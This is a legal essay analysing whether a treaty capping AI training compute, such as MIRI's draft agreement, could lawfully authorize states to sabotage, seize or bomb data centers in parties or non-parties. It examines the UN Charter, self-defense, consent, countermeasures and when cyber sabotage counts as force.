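# Whether an international AI treaty can lawfully authorize force against violators or non-parties

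## The rules on force and treaties that decide the question

Some proposed AI treaties would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, and would let member states sabotage, seize or bomb facilities that break the cap. Two bodies of international law bear on whether a treaty could lawfully authorize such force: the law on the use of force, which centers on the Charter of the United Nations, and the law of treaties, which determines whom an agreement binds and what it cannot do.

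One such draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to stop the development of AI more capable than humans. Under the limits in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and any chip cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored facility. Those limits are low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own roughly that many. OpenAI used more than ten times the permitted computation to train GPT-4.

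Suppose a group of states signs a treaty on these terms. A company in one of them starts a training run above the limit, and that state's government does nothing. May the other members lawfully bomb the data center because the treaty authorizes it?

### The ban on force and the grounds for using it

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. The rule applies to members "in their international relations", so it covers a state that bombs a data center in a neighboring country but not a government that sends its own police into one on its own soil. The ban on threats also creates a difficulty for a treaty clause that authorizes force in order to deter violations.

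*Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention* (Hathaway, Brower and colleagues, 2013) reports that most scholars reject a narrow reading of the Charter's words about territory and independence, because the drafters meant to ban non-defensive force absolutely and added the closing phrase to shut loopholes. On the narrow reading, a precise strike on one building might fall outside the ban because it takes no land and topples no government. Lawyers have been drawn to this reading for decades, and some scholars used it to defend humanitarian intervention, meaning force to stop mass killing in another country. An adviser who bases an AI clause on the narrow reading starts from a minority position.

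The ban on force does not depend on the Charter alone. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, found in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* that customary law also prohibits force between states. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026), an analysis of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, likewise states that the core rules on force, including the right of self-defense, bind all states as custom.

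Lawyers recognize three grounds on which one state may use force on another's territory.

Governments plead self-defense more readily than any other ground for using force. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member, and allies may help. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and the defending state must report to the Council immediately. Read literally, Article 51 does not allow a state to act before the attack occurs. Customary law allows somewhat earlier action, but how much earlier is disputed. Under the usual standard, the *Caroline* test, a state may strike first only when the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". D'Alessandra describes two current ways of reading imminence. On the temporal reading, the attack must already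 be on its way. On the contextual reading, the state need only be facing its last chance to avert the attack. A danger that is merely real and persistent satisfies neither, and D'Alessandra concludes that the public evidence on Iran in February 2026 did not meet the standard.

MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 and adds that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" because an AI threat could grow quickly. Its supporters would naturally invoke the last-window reading, since they believe nobody can undo a superintelligence once it exists. But both readings concern the imminence of an *armed attack*, so the self-defense case depends mostly on a further argument linking a company's training of a model to an armed attack by someone.

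The Security Council can also authorize force under Chapter VII of the Charter if it has found a threat to the peace and no permanent member vetoes the resolution.

The remaining ground is consent, which the Charter's text does not mention. Hathaway and colleagues explain that a state may still agree to the use of force on its own territory, and the court in *Nicaragua* treated intervention at a government's request as allowable. The reasoning is that Article 2(4) bans force *against* a state's territory or independence, and force that the state's legitimate government has agreed to is arguably against neither.

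A state can consent to force on its territory in two ways. It gives ad hoc consent when it permits a particular operation, as when a government that has lost control of a data center asks its neighbors to disable it. It gives advance consent when it joins a treaty that lets other members use force later, for example to disable illegal data centers. If a later government objects to a strike, the states carrying it out can rely only on the advance consent. Scholars disagree about whether such a treaty is valid. Ian Brownlie wrote in 1963 that states may lawfully confer a right of armed intervention by treaty, and Hathaway and colleagues agree, calling such a treaty a kind of prospective consent. Louis Henkin, writing about the US invasion of Panama, held that it would be void. The dispute matters for an AI treaty because the state most likely to become a target is one that agreed to the use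 of force and later changed its mind.

### How a treaty binds, and what lies beyond its reach

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. MIRI's strike clause first appeared in September 2025 as *Article XII* of a "Treaty" published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By November the same clause was in an "Agreement", but under the Convention's definition the change of name makes no legal difference.

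A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Signing does not always make a state a party, because many treaties also require ratification, a later formal act. Until it ratifies, a signatory owes little more than a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. To determine whether the state with the offending data center is a party, an adviser would first check when it signed, when it ratified, and when the treaty entered into force.

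Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith. A party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform, so a government could not argue that its statutes gave it no power to close a private facility. Unless the parties intend otherwise, the treaty also applies to each party's entire territory.

Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, observes that the Convention's drafters knew private law better than public law, and so saw a treaty as a contract between states rather than as legislation. Klabbers thinks this view poorly suits complicated regimes, and an AI treaty with inspectors, a technical body and a strike clause would be highly complicated. The contract model still gives a fair first idea of a treaty's limits. Two neighbors can agree that each may enter the other's garden, but their agreement cannot give them a right to enter a third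 neighbor's garden or to do something the law forbids regardless of their consent.

Under the *pacta tertiis* rule, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state without that state's consent. A treaty rule can still bind non-parties if it becomes customary law.

A rule of customary law binds states generally only if states both follow it and accept it as law. Hathaway and colleagues examined eight interventions, from India's in East Pakistan in 1971 to NATO's in Kosovo in 1999, in which states claimed humanitarian purposes and acted without Security Council authorization. The intervening states always invoked self-defense or the consent of the state concerned as well, and other governments disagreed about whether to approve. Hathaway and colleagues conclude that this record does not support a customary right of humanitarian intervention.

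The same test applies to the precedents MIRI cites for its strike clause. Its draft lists the Stuxnet cyberattack, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These episodes show that states sometimes attack facilities they fear. They would count toward a customary right only if they also showed that states accept such attacks as lawful.

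A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule of general international law that no treaty may set aside. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, explains how to identify one in *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022). Such a norm usually starts as a customary rule. It becomes peremptory when states recognize not only that it is law but also that nobody may contract out of it. Recognition by a "very large and representative majority" of states is enough, so a few dissenters cannot block the norm. The Commission's list of examples begins with the prohibition of aggression, but lawyers disagree over how much force short of aggression the norm covers.

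A treaty is entirely void if it conflicts with an existing peremptory norm when states conclude it, and the parties cannot save the rest by removing the offending clause. If an AI treaty's strike clause conflicted with such a norm, the treaty's compute caps and inspections would be void too. States seldom argue that a treaty is invalid. Klabbers quotes Anthony Aust, a former British Foreign Office lawyer, who remembered only one occasion in more than thirty-five years of practice when a state suggested that an existing treaty might be invalid. If a treaty authorized bombing, the target would probably raise the argument after a strike, in reply to a state that had relied on the treaty.

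### Three claims about what a strike clause does

When people say that an AI treaty "authorizes" force, they may mean any of three things, and the law treats each differently.

The most ambitious claim is that the treaty *creates a right* to use force, so that bombing a data center, which would have been unlawful before, becomes lawful because the parties agreed to it. The second paragraph of Article XII of MIRI's draft reads this way. It "authorizes tailored Protective Actions" (the draft's name for sabotage, seizure and strikes) against a state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party". MIRI uses the same verb in its summary, but elsewhere in the summary it writes that the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to carry out narrow cyber and military operations. Acknowledging a right assumes that it already exists, and Article XII's first paragraph names Article 51 of the UN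 Charter as the supposed source. If self-defense does extend that far, the parties don't need a treaty to create the right, and if it doesn't, acknowledging the right won't create it.

A more modest claim is that the treaty records consent. On this view, each party agrees by joining to certain future operations on its own territory, and the right to strike comes from the host state's permission. No paragraph of Article XII states this explicitly, so a lawyer would have to infer it from the breadth of the second paragraph. The draft's withdrawal article makes that inference even harder. Under it, a state that has left the agreement "remains subject to Protective Actions", so the supposed consent would outlast membership.

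The most modest claim is that the treaty only *removes objections* among its parties. In the eighth paragraph of Article XII, the parties agree not to regard measured Protective Actions as provocative or as aggression, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. Such a promise could matter a great deal in a crisis, especially between nuclear powers. But promising not to retaliate against a strike does not by itself make the strike lawful.

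An example shows how much the claims differ. Suppose States A, B and C belong to the treaty, State D does not, and A bombs a data center in B.

- If the treaty created a right, A has wronged nobody, and it could have bombed a data center in D on the same basis.
- If the treaty recorded consent, A's defense is that B agreed. That defense is useless for a strike in D.
- If the treaty only removed objections, B and C have promised not to retaliate, while D has promised nothing. And if the strike breached a peremptory norm, the International Law Commission's conclusions allow any state, D included, to invoke A's responsibility.

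A drafter therefore has to know which of the three the clause is meant to achieve before choosing among "authorizes", "consents to" and "will not object to".

### The order of the tests

A legal adviser can take the questions in this order for a given clause and operation. Some measures don't require every question. For example, the analysis of a visa ban always ends by the second question.

1. What does the clause permit, against whom, and who decides that the conditions are met?
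2. Is the measure a use of force? Air strikes plainly are, while cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips need closer sorting.
3. If it is force, does the clause conflict with a peremptory norm, so that the treaty is void?
4. Did the state where the operation takes place consent, and does that consent still hold on the day?
5. Without consent, does the UN Charter supply another ground, and what happens where the treaty and the Charter conflict?
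6. What changes if the target state never joined the treaty or has left it, or if the data center belongs to a private company?

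## What AI treaty proposals would allow, and the legal grounds they give

The proposal to bomb data centers under an AI agreement predates any treaty text. In a 2023 TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that governments should agree on a ceiling for computing power and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant a data center in "a country outside the agreement", and the passage gives no legal ground for striking one. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this meant attacking countries whether or not they had joined the agreement.

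*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* ("the Treaty") appeared in September 2025 on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law", and they ask states to negotiate the whole text and have experts review it. In November, MIRI's technical governance team reworked the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* ("the Agreement"), which drops the admission but keeps the request for expert review. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI included MIRI's report in its conference proceedings in July 2026.

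### Article XII, paragraph by paragraph

The two versions of Article XII are nearly identical. The main difference is that parties "shall not" regard a strike as provocative under the Treaty, while under the Agreement they "do not". Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for duties, so a party that wanted to retaliate could argue that the Agreement only describes an expectation. That argument is weak because the Agreement also provides for entry into force and formal withdrawal, as binding treaties do, but changing "do not" back to "shall not" would rule it out.

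Paragraph 1 explains why force may be necessary and contains the self-defense claim.

Paragraph 2 allows a party to act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or "imminently intends" to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying artificial superintelligence (ASI) in violation of any of six articles. Those articles cover the general ban, training limits, chip consolidation, chip production, monitoring of chip use, and restricted research.

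Few companies would admit to building something that could kill everyone, but the word "aimed" does not require an admission. Under Article II's definition of ASI, the parties assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to create one. The MIRI report counts between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. A company that repeated such a run would meet the trigger without any evidence about what it hoped to build. A university that kept twenty H100s in an undeclared room would breach the article on chip consolidation, but the presumption covers only the training limits, so a state that wanted to strike would need separate evidence of the university's aim.

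For non-parties the trigger has a hole in it, because a state that never accepted the six articles cannot violate them.

Paragraph 2 also makes Protective Actions a last resort. Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could leave the last-resort rule with little effect, because both drafts are based on the belief that AI threats develop unusually fast, and a party could therefore call almost any suspected training run time-sensitive.

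Under paragraph 3, a party may, for example, sabotage AI development through cyber operations, intercept or seize chip clusters, destroy AI hardware by military action, or physically disable particular facilities. The paragraph doesn't rank these measures or require stronger evidence for the more violent ones. Evidence that is sufficient for a cyber operation is therefore also sufficient for a missile strike, as long as the strike is "necessary and proportionate".

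The next two paragraphs limit how a party carries out an operation. Parties must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That wording is looser than the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Paragraph 5 prohibits regime change, resource extraction, taking territory and "permanent occupation", but leaves open whether a party could occupy a chip factory for a year.

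Under paragraph 6, the acting state publishes a Protective Action Statement when the operation begins or as soon as security permits. The statement explains the operation's purpose, identifies the targeted activities and assets, and gives the conditions under which the operation will stop, but it need not include the evidence.

An operation ends under paragraph 7 when the coalition certifies that the activities have ceased, when someone verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated. The Treaty also requires action to stop once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is gone, but it creates no body of that name. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk by the MIRI report's lead author on the unfinished draft, called the planned agency the IAIA, so "AIAI" is probably a garbled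 leftover of that name. The Agreement corrects the error.

In paragraph 8, the parties promise not to retaliate, and they also agree that a qualifying Protective Action is not a "justification for the use of force". Read literally, this means a party gives up its right to shoot at bombers approaching its data center if the attack meets the article's requirements. Its air force would have to judge whether the attack was necessary and proportionate while the planes were on their way.

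Under paragraph 9, the Executive Council, the governing body in both drafts, reviews each action afterward. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the remedies in Article XI, which are meant mainly for AI violations: extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation of further Protective Actions. These remedies do not include compensation for a wrongly bombed state.

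Article I, one of two other articles that extend the clause, requires each party to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other parties to prevent ASI development in non-party states. A party would probably be allowed to refuse another party the use of an air base, but closing its airspace to that party's bombers might count as impeding them.

Article XV lets a party withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that time, it must transfer its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to approved control or permanently disable them. Under paragraph 4, a state that has withdrawn can still face Protective Actions, whether or not its earlier consent survives. According to MIRI's commentary, the remaining parties would see a state that leaves as giving up the right to AI infrastructure.

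### Who decides on a strike

Neither draft requires a party to get permission before it strikes. Paragraph 2 uses the words "a State Party may undertake", so each government judges for itself whether its evidence is credible. Under Article XI the Council may find a violation and recommend Protective Actions, but a party can strike without a recommendation. The same article provides for a request for clarification, with a reply due in five days, but only where one party has concerns about another, so a non-party has no right to be asked before it is attacked.

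The MIRI report expresses hope that these deadlines are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling, but acknowledges that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it thinks its security requires.

The drafts differ greatly in who sits on the Council and how it votes.

| | The Treaty | The Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; others may join |
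| Voting | Usually by majority, with no veto | Consensus |
| Review of a strike | The Council reviews it and reports to a conference of all parties | The Council reviews it |
| Changing Article XII | All parties accept, or none rejects within 90 days a change the Council recommends | The Council's members agree |

The Treaty's Council has the same composition as the Security Council, but no state can block a decision alone. If all fifteen members voted, eight could condemn an American strike as disproportionate. Under the Agreement, the United States could block that finding by withholding its agreement, and China could do the same after a Chinese strike. The review in paragraph 9 would therefore restrain every party except the United States and China, which are the two best able to carry out a strike.

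MIRI prefers a small council because such a council can act quickly, and because MIRI thinks no AI agreement can work without both powers. Those are sensible political reasons, but they leave a legal problem. A third state that joins the Agreement accepts a strike clause that two other governments can rewrite without its vote (last row of the table), which makes it harder to say what the state agreed to. The training limits can change even faster, because in both drafts the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, may change them immediately for thirty days if waiting would pose a security risk.

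### The self-defense recital

Paragraph 1 of Article XII cites Article 51 and "longstanding precedent" for the right of self-defense, which nobody disputes. The next sentence extends that right to pre-emptive action against ASI. This extension is disputed, and the sentence cites no law to support it.

Lawyers call a passage like this a recital, which records what the parties believe and imposes no duty. Recitals usually appear in a preamble, and moving one into a numbered article doesn't make it override other treaties.

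If forty of the Charter's 193 parties joined an AI treaty and declared that Article 51 covers pre-emptive strikes on data centers, their declaration would not settle what the Article means. Under the Vienna Convention, a later agreement about a treaty's meaning is an authoritative guide only if it is "between the parties", which for the Charter means all 193. The forty states could not amend Article 51 on their own either, since an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The Convention does let some parties to a treaty modify it among themselves, but only if they leave the other parties' rights intact, including the right not to be attacked.

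If one of the forty parties strikes a data center in one of the 153 non-parties, the recital is evidence only of what the attacker and its allies think. The target can rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter as it stood before the treaty, and may invoke it against the attacker.

The recital carries more weight between parties. A government that has declared ASI development anywhere a threat to all would struggle to argue later that its own program threatened nobody. If nearly every state made the same declaration and the rest acquiesced, this could also help change the general law over time, though forty signatures would only be a start.

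A government that already accepts pre-emptive self-defense would still find that Article XII departs from its conditions:

- In paragraph 2 the word "imminently" describes a plan to begin AI activities, not an armed attack, so a state could meet the condition by preparing to start a training run.
- Anticipatory force must be limited to what is needed to counter the attack. The drafts measure necessity and proportionality against the AI activity that the strike is meant to prevent.
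- In the immediate report that Article 51 requires, as D’Alessandra notes, the state using force must justify it to the Security Council. A Protective Action Statement is addressed to the public, can wait until security permits, and need not contain a legal justification.

A drafter could fix the reporting gap with one sentence. The other two gaps are harder to fix because they come from the clause's purpose. Its supporters want to act long before anything resembling an attack.

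MIRI also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for "explicitly legal military action". Chapter VII does allow such action, but the power to authorize it belongs to the Security Council, and a group of states can't acquire that power by signing their own treaty. Article XII of MIRI's proposed treaty lists an appeal to the Council alongside visa bans, as one of the milder steps to try before force. If the Council declined to act, the treaty would still let a party use force.

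### What the cited precedents support

These drafts use "precedent" in two senses. In the annotations, it means evidence that states are able and willing to do something. The MIRI report argues that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms to be "politically and practically feasible", and Scher cited Stuxnet and the bombing of Iran to show that "countries are sometimes willing to use military force". Both points are fair. Paragraph 1, however, uses "longstanding precedent" as a source of legal right. An episode can support such a right only if the state that acted made a legal claim and other states accepted it to some extent.

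Covert sabotage such as Stuxnet is a poor source of law because it gives other states no legal claim to accept or reject. The report says only that the United States and Israel "reportedly" collaborated on Stuxnet, and neither government publicly defended the operation as lawful.

When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 (Operation Desert Fox), their legal argument relied on Security Council resolutions rather than self-defense. The Council had authorized force against Iraq in 1990 and set disarmament conditions for the ceasefire in 1991. The two governments argued that Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors had revived the 1990 authorization. Russia and China rejected this in the Council. Even if the argument was right, it depended on an earlier Council resolution authorizing force, and an AI coalition would have no such authorization to revive.

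The drafters cite Resolution 1718 to show that a state can still face enforcement after leaving a treaty. The Security Council adopted the resolution after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, despite the country's announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea had to comply because it was a member of the UN. The Council acted under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers measures short of armed force, so the resolution did not authorize bombing. The resolution shows that leaving an arms treaty doesn't free a state from the Security Council's authority, but it doesn't give the remaining parties any power to enforce the treaty themselves.

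The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites are the closest match to what Article XII envisages. Two states attacked facilities in a third to stop a technology before it was finished. According to D'Alessandra, both seemed to argue that they faced the last window of opportunity to avert the threat. They also claimed they were already in an armed conflict with Iran, and Israel has often maintained that an existing conflict removes the need for a new justification. International lawyers disagreed about whether the facts met even the last-window test. *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026), published by the Center for International Policy, describes the American strikes as part of a pattern of treating the ban on force as optional.

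The war that began in February 2026 then weakened the precedent. In a letter to the UN on March 10, the United States claimed to be defending itself and Israel, and described Iran's conduct as a long pattern of "ongoing attacks". D'Alessandra replies that there were no active hostilities between the United States and Iran before the operation began, and reports that most experts reject the US justifications. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen had treated the imminence of the nuclear threat as an important factor in judging the 2025 strikes. By 2026, they argued, those strikes had set Iran's program back, so the threat was less imminent and a new attack was harder to justify. By the same reasoning, if an AI coalition's first strike destroyed most of a country's chips, the coalition would lose much of its legal case for a second.

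Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, gave another reason, which he later retracted. He said the United States had to strike first because Israel was going to attack Iran anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich answered that a state can't preempt the response to an attack in which it is involved. An AI coalition could easily be tempted to make Rubio's argument, since its members would share intelligence and expect to suffer retaliation together.

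Many American allies refused to let the United States launch attacks from bases on their territory, and D'Alessandra links their caution to the risk of being held legally responsible for helping. By the end of March 2026, twenty-two countries had offered only to escort tankers after the fighting ended or to allow the use of bases for defensive operations.

The fairly muted criticism of the war is the one piece of evidence on the other side. D'Alessandra reports that some scholars read it as a sign that states may come to accept a right of "self-preservation" against existential threats. Article XII's supporters would welcome such a right, because it might not depend on an armed attack. But governments stay quiet about an ally's war for many reasons, and the refusals over bases suggest that these allies had not changed their view of the law.

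MIRI also lists few precedents for such an important clause. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed the historical record of international sabotage against military and private projects as a question for research. It added that past sabotage had typically happened in wartime, and that destroying data centers would be "a dramatic escalation" in relations between the United States and China.

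### Proposals without a strike clause

Other proposals make no such legal claim. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers will deter one another from seizing an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call this the default regime, meaning it needs no treaty. A state might begin with espionage, then use insiders or hackers to corrupt a rival's training run, and in dire circumstances threaten assets unrelated to AI. Their argument is about what states can do and have reason to do, and it gives states no new right. Without a treaty, the attacker can't claim that the target consented in advance, and nobody has promised not to retaliate. Threats against non-AI assets would also fall outside Article XII, which limits Protective Actions to preventing ASI.

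An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, unlike MIRI's, does not authorize force. Its cap starts at the same figure, 10²⁴ operations. Each party prepares and tests plans for halting dangerous training on its own territory, and reports suspected dangerous development anywhere to the Security Council. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. One article requires "appropriate measures" of enforcement, but a state would have trouble arguing that this permits bombing, because the same treaty calls for peaceful settlement. Miotti (2026) has since renewed the call for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

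MIRI considered leaving force out of its proposal too. Its report acknowledges that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit, but gives two reasons for stating it explicitly. Deterrence is central to the plan, and it works better when everyone knows the consequences of a violation. An explicit clause can also include safeguards, such as the public statement and the later review, that an unwritten understanding would lack.

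The safeguards are a real advantage, even if the Agreement's version of the review is weak. Explicitly authorizing force as a deterrent, however, has a legal drawback. If a treaty doesn't mention force, its members' position under the Charter is unchanged, and they can still argue self-defense if the facts support it. If the treaty states that they may bomb a non-party for training a model, the non-party can challenge the legality of that provision before any attack takes place.

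## Sorting enforcement measures by whether they use force

Article XII uses one term and one standard of evidence for hacking, chip seizures and missile strikes. International law treats them very differently, and a coalition would not need a strike clause to take several of the measures it would try first.

A state may take merely unfriendly measures against another state, such as refusing visas, unless it has promised not to. Lawyers call this *retorsion*. A measure that breaches a duty to the target but doesn't amount to force is lawful only if the target consents or a recognized legal excuse applies. Force is lawful only in self-defense, with Security Council authorization, or with the host state's consent.

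| Measure | Is it force? | What makes it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to export chips | No | Nothing special, unless a trade treaty forbids it |
| Sanctions and visa bans | No | Nothing special, unless a treaty forbids them |
| Freezing assets | No | Domestic law for most private assets; often a countermeasure for a state's own |
| On-site inspection | No, if the host admits the inspectors | The host state's consent |
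| Cyber sabotage | Yes, if it does serious physical damage; otherwise disputed | Below the threshold, consent or a countermeasure; above it, a ground for using force |
| Boarding a ship at sea | Usually policing, if the flag state agrees | The flag state's consent |
| Seizing chips on land | Yes, if troops do it | The host state's consent, or another ground for using force |
| Airstrike | Yes | A ground for using force |

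### Economic pressure and inspections

States have long agreed that economic pressure is not force. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, an online survey of national positions by a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, notes that the Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force. In its 2019 position, the Dutch government quoted its legal advisers as saying that suspending trade or freezing assets can hurt a state badly, but that nobody has yet treated it as prohibited force.

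A measure that doesn't use force can still be unlawful. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary ban on intervention, but did breach a commercial treaty between the two countries. A chip embargo would raise a similar problem under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which prohibits most import and export restrictions but has an exception for national security. When European and other states banned Argentine imports during the 1982 Falklands crisis, some GATT members disputed that the exception applied. An adviser would therefore check the trade treaties that bind both states before calling an embargo retorsion.

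Refusing to sell chips may also be the most effective lawful measure. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the concentration of the chip supply chain to track new chips, and that concentration would also let a few exporting states cut off supply to a country that refused to join.

Asset freezes are harder to classify. A government that freezes a foreign company's bank account acts mainly under its own law, though an investment treaty may protect the company. Freezing another state's central bank reserves could breach that state's immunity and several agreements.

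Inspection depends entirely on consent. MIRI's draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, and a party agrees to this by joining. If the host later refuses access, inspectors who break in violate its sovereignty, and using soldiers to force entry turns the inspection into a military operation.

### Seizures on land and air strikes

An airstrike on a data center is the clearest example of force. Brazil's statement in the CCDCOE survey cites the General Assembly's definition of aggression, which lists bombardment, invasion, military occupation and the blockade of ports. Using a navy to stop others' deliveries to a country's ports is therefore force, while refusing to sell that country chips is not.

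Troops who cross a border to carry off a chip cluster also use force, even if nobody resists. It is less clear whether a few unarmed agents who steal chips from a warehouse do, because some lawyers think Article 2(4) doesn't cover very minor violence. The agents would still violate the host state's sovereignty. After Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council said the act affected Argentina's sovereignty and asked Israel to make reparation.

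### When cyber sabotage becomes force

Most governments classify a cyber operation by its results. Under the scale-and-effects test, an operation is a use of force if its harm is comparable in kind and extent to the harm conventional weapons do. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from *Nicaragua*, where the court used it to separate armed attacks from lesser uses of force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of cyber law by experts, applied it to the lower threshold for a use of force, and many governments followed.

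There is little dispute about physical damage. US Defense Department lawyers, for example, ask whether the damage would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. Malware that switched off a data center's cooling and burned out thousands of chips would probably qualify. But the amount of damage also matters. In a Cyber Policy Portal scenario, one state's armed forces destroy another's military servers, which take months to replace. The analysis concludes only that this may be force, depending on the damage and on how badly military communications are disrupted.

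Governments disagree about whether an operation that causes no physical damage counts as force. This matters for AI because a saboteur could corrupt a training run or delete a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without damaging any chips.

- France does not rule out calling such an operation force, and would consider who launched it, how deeply it intruded, and what it targeted.
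- Norway would include digital sabotage that severely disrupts a power grid or destabilizes the banking system. The Government of Denmark takes a similar view of an attack on a financial system that causes significant economic damage.
- Ireland would include serious loss of function in critical infrastructure.
- Italy calls loss of function without physical damage a controversial case.
- Israel ties force to expected physical damage, injury or death, but says there may be room to reconsider as practice develops.

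Deleting a model's weights is not force under Israel's view. It could be under Norway's, but only if it severely disrupted the country. A company that loses a training run loses money and time, so an adviser could reasonably put the deletion below the threshold. The answer might change if the saboteur shut down a whole data center where local hospitals or banks ran their software.

Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the manual, has proposed factors for such cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* describes severity, where physical harm alone can be enough to count as force, and immediacy, meaning how soon the consequences appear. Denmark's list adds directness, invasiveness, measurability, military character, state involvement and whether that kind of act is presumed legal. Corrupting a training run would score low on immediacy if engineers discovered it only weeks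 later, but high on invasiveness if the intruders had to penetrate a guarded network. Lawyers can base arguments on these factors, but the factors have no set weights.

Many governments have now published opinions on the test. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu found that 27 of NATO's 32 members had a national or EU position by early 2026. The published positions base the test on effects rather than means, and many would take severe economic harm into account. But The National (2026) reports that a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force was removed after objections. There is also little state practice to compare with these opinions. Brazil observed in 2021 that no state was known to have claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on force.

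Sabotage that falls short of a use of force may still be unlawful. Most NATO members would treat it as a breach of sovereignty if it did substantial harm, although Britain regards sovereignty as a principle and not as a separate rule that a state can breach. Sabotage may also be prohibited intervention, which means coercing a state over matters it is free to decide. Hacking a non-party's laboratories until its government gives up AI research looks very much like prohibited intervention.

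Classification also affects how the victim may lawfully respond. Most states reserve the right of self-defense for armed attacks, the gravest uses of force. The United States does not distinguish armed attacks from other uses of force, so a coalition that used malware to destroy a few racks of American chips might face a military response that Washington considered lawful but most of its allies did not.

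### Countermeasures against a party in breach

Suppose State B, a party to an AI treaty, lets a company train a model above the treaty's cap. State A, another party, wants to hack the company's servers to interrupt the training run without damaging the servers. If the hack would violate B's sovereignty, A might still excuse it as a countermeasure, which is a non-forcible, normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop a breach. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its Articles on State Responsibility.

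B must actually be in breach. A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if A has misread the evidence, A becomes the wrongdoer. This is stricter than Article XII, which requires only "credible evidence".

A must also be an *injured* state. Under Article 42, a breach of a duty owed to a group injures every other member if it radically changes their position regarding further performance of the duty. The Commission's standard example is a disarmament treaty, where each party holds back only because the others do. A compute cap works much the same way, so A has a good argument that B's breach injures every other party.

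Before acting, A must call on B to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets a state skip the announcement and the offer when it urgently needs to preserve its rights. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a temporary asset freeze, which a government with advance warning could avoid by moving its money. A training run due to finish within days might also justify skipping these steps, though A would still have to demand that B stop it.

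The measure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", but it doesn't have to match the injury exactly. A 1978 arbitration arose after France stopped Pan Am from changing to smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal found the response acceptable although it cost the French side more, because a principle of air transport policy was also at stake. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia, the International Court of Justice found a response disproportionate. Hungary had unjustifiably abandoned a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, Slovakia's predecessor, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

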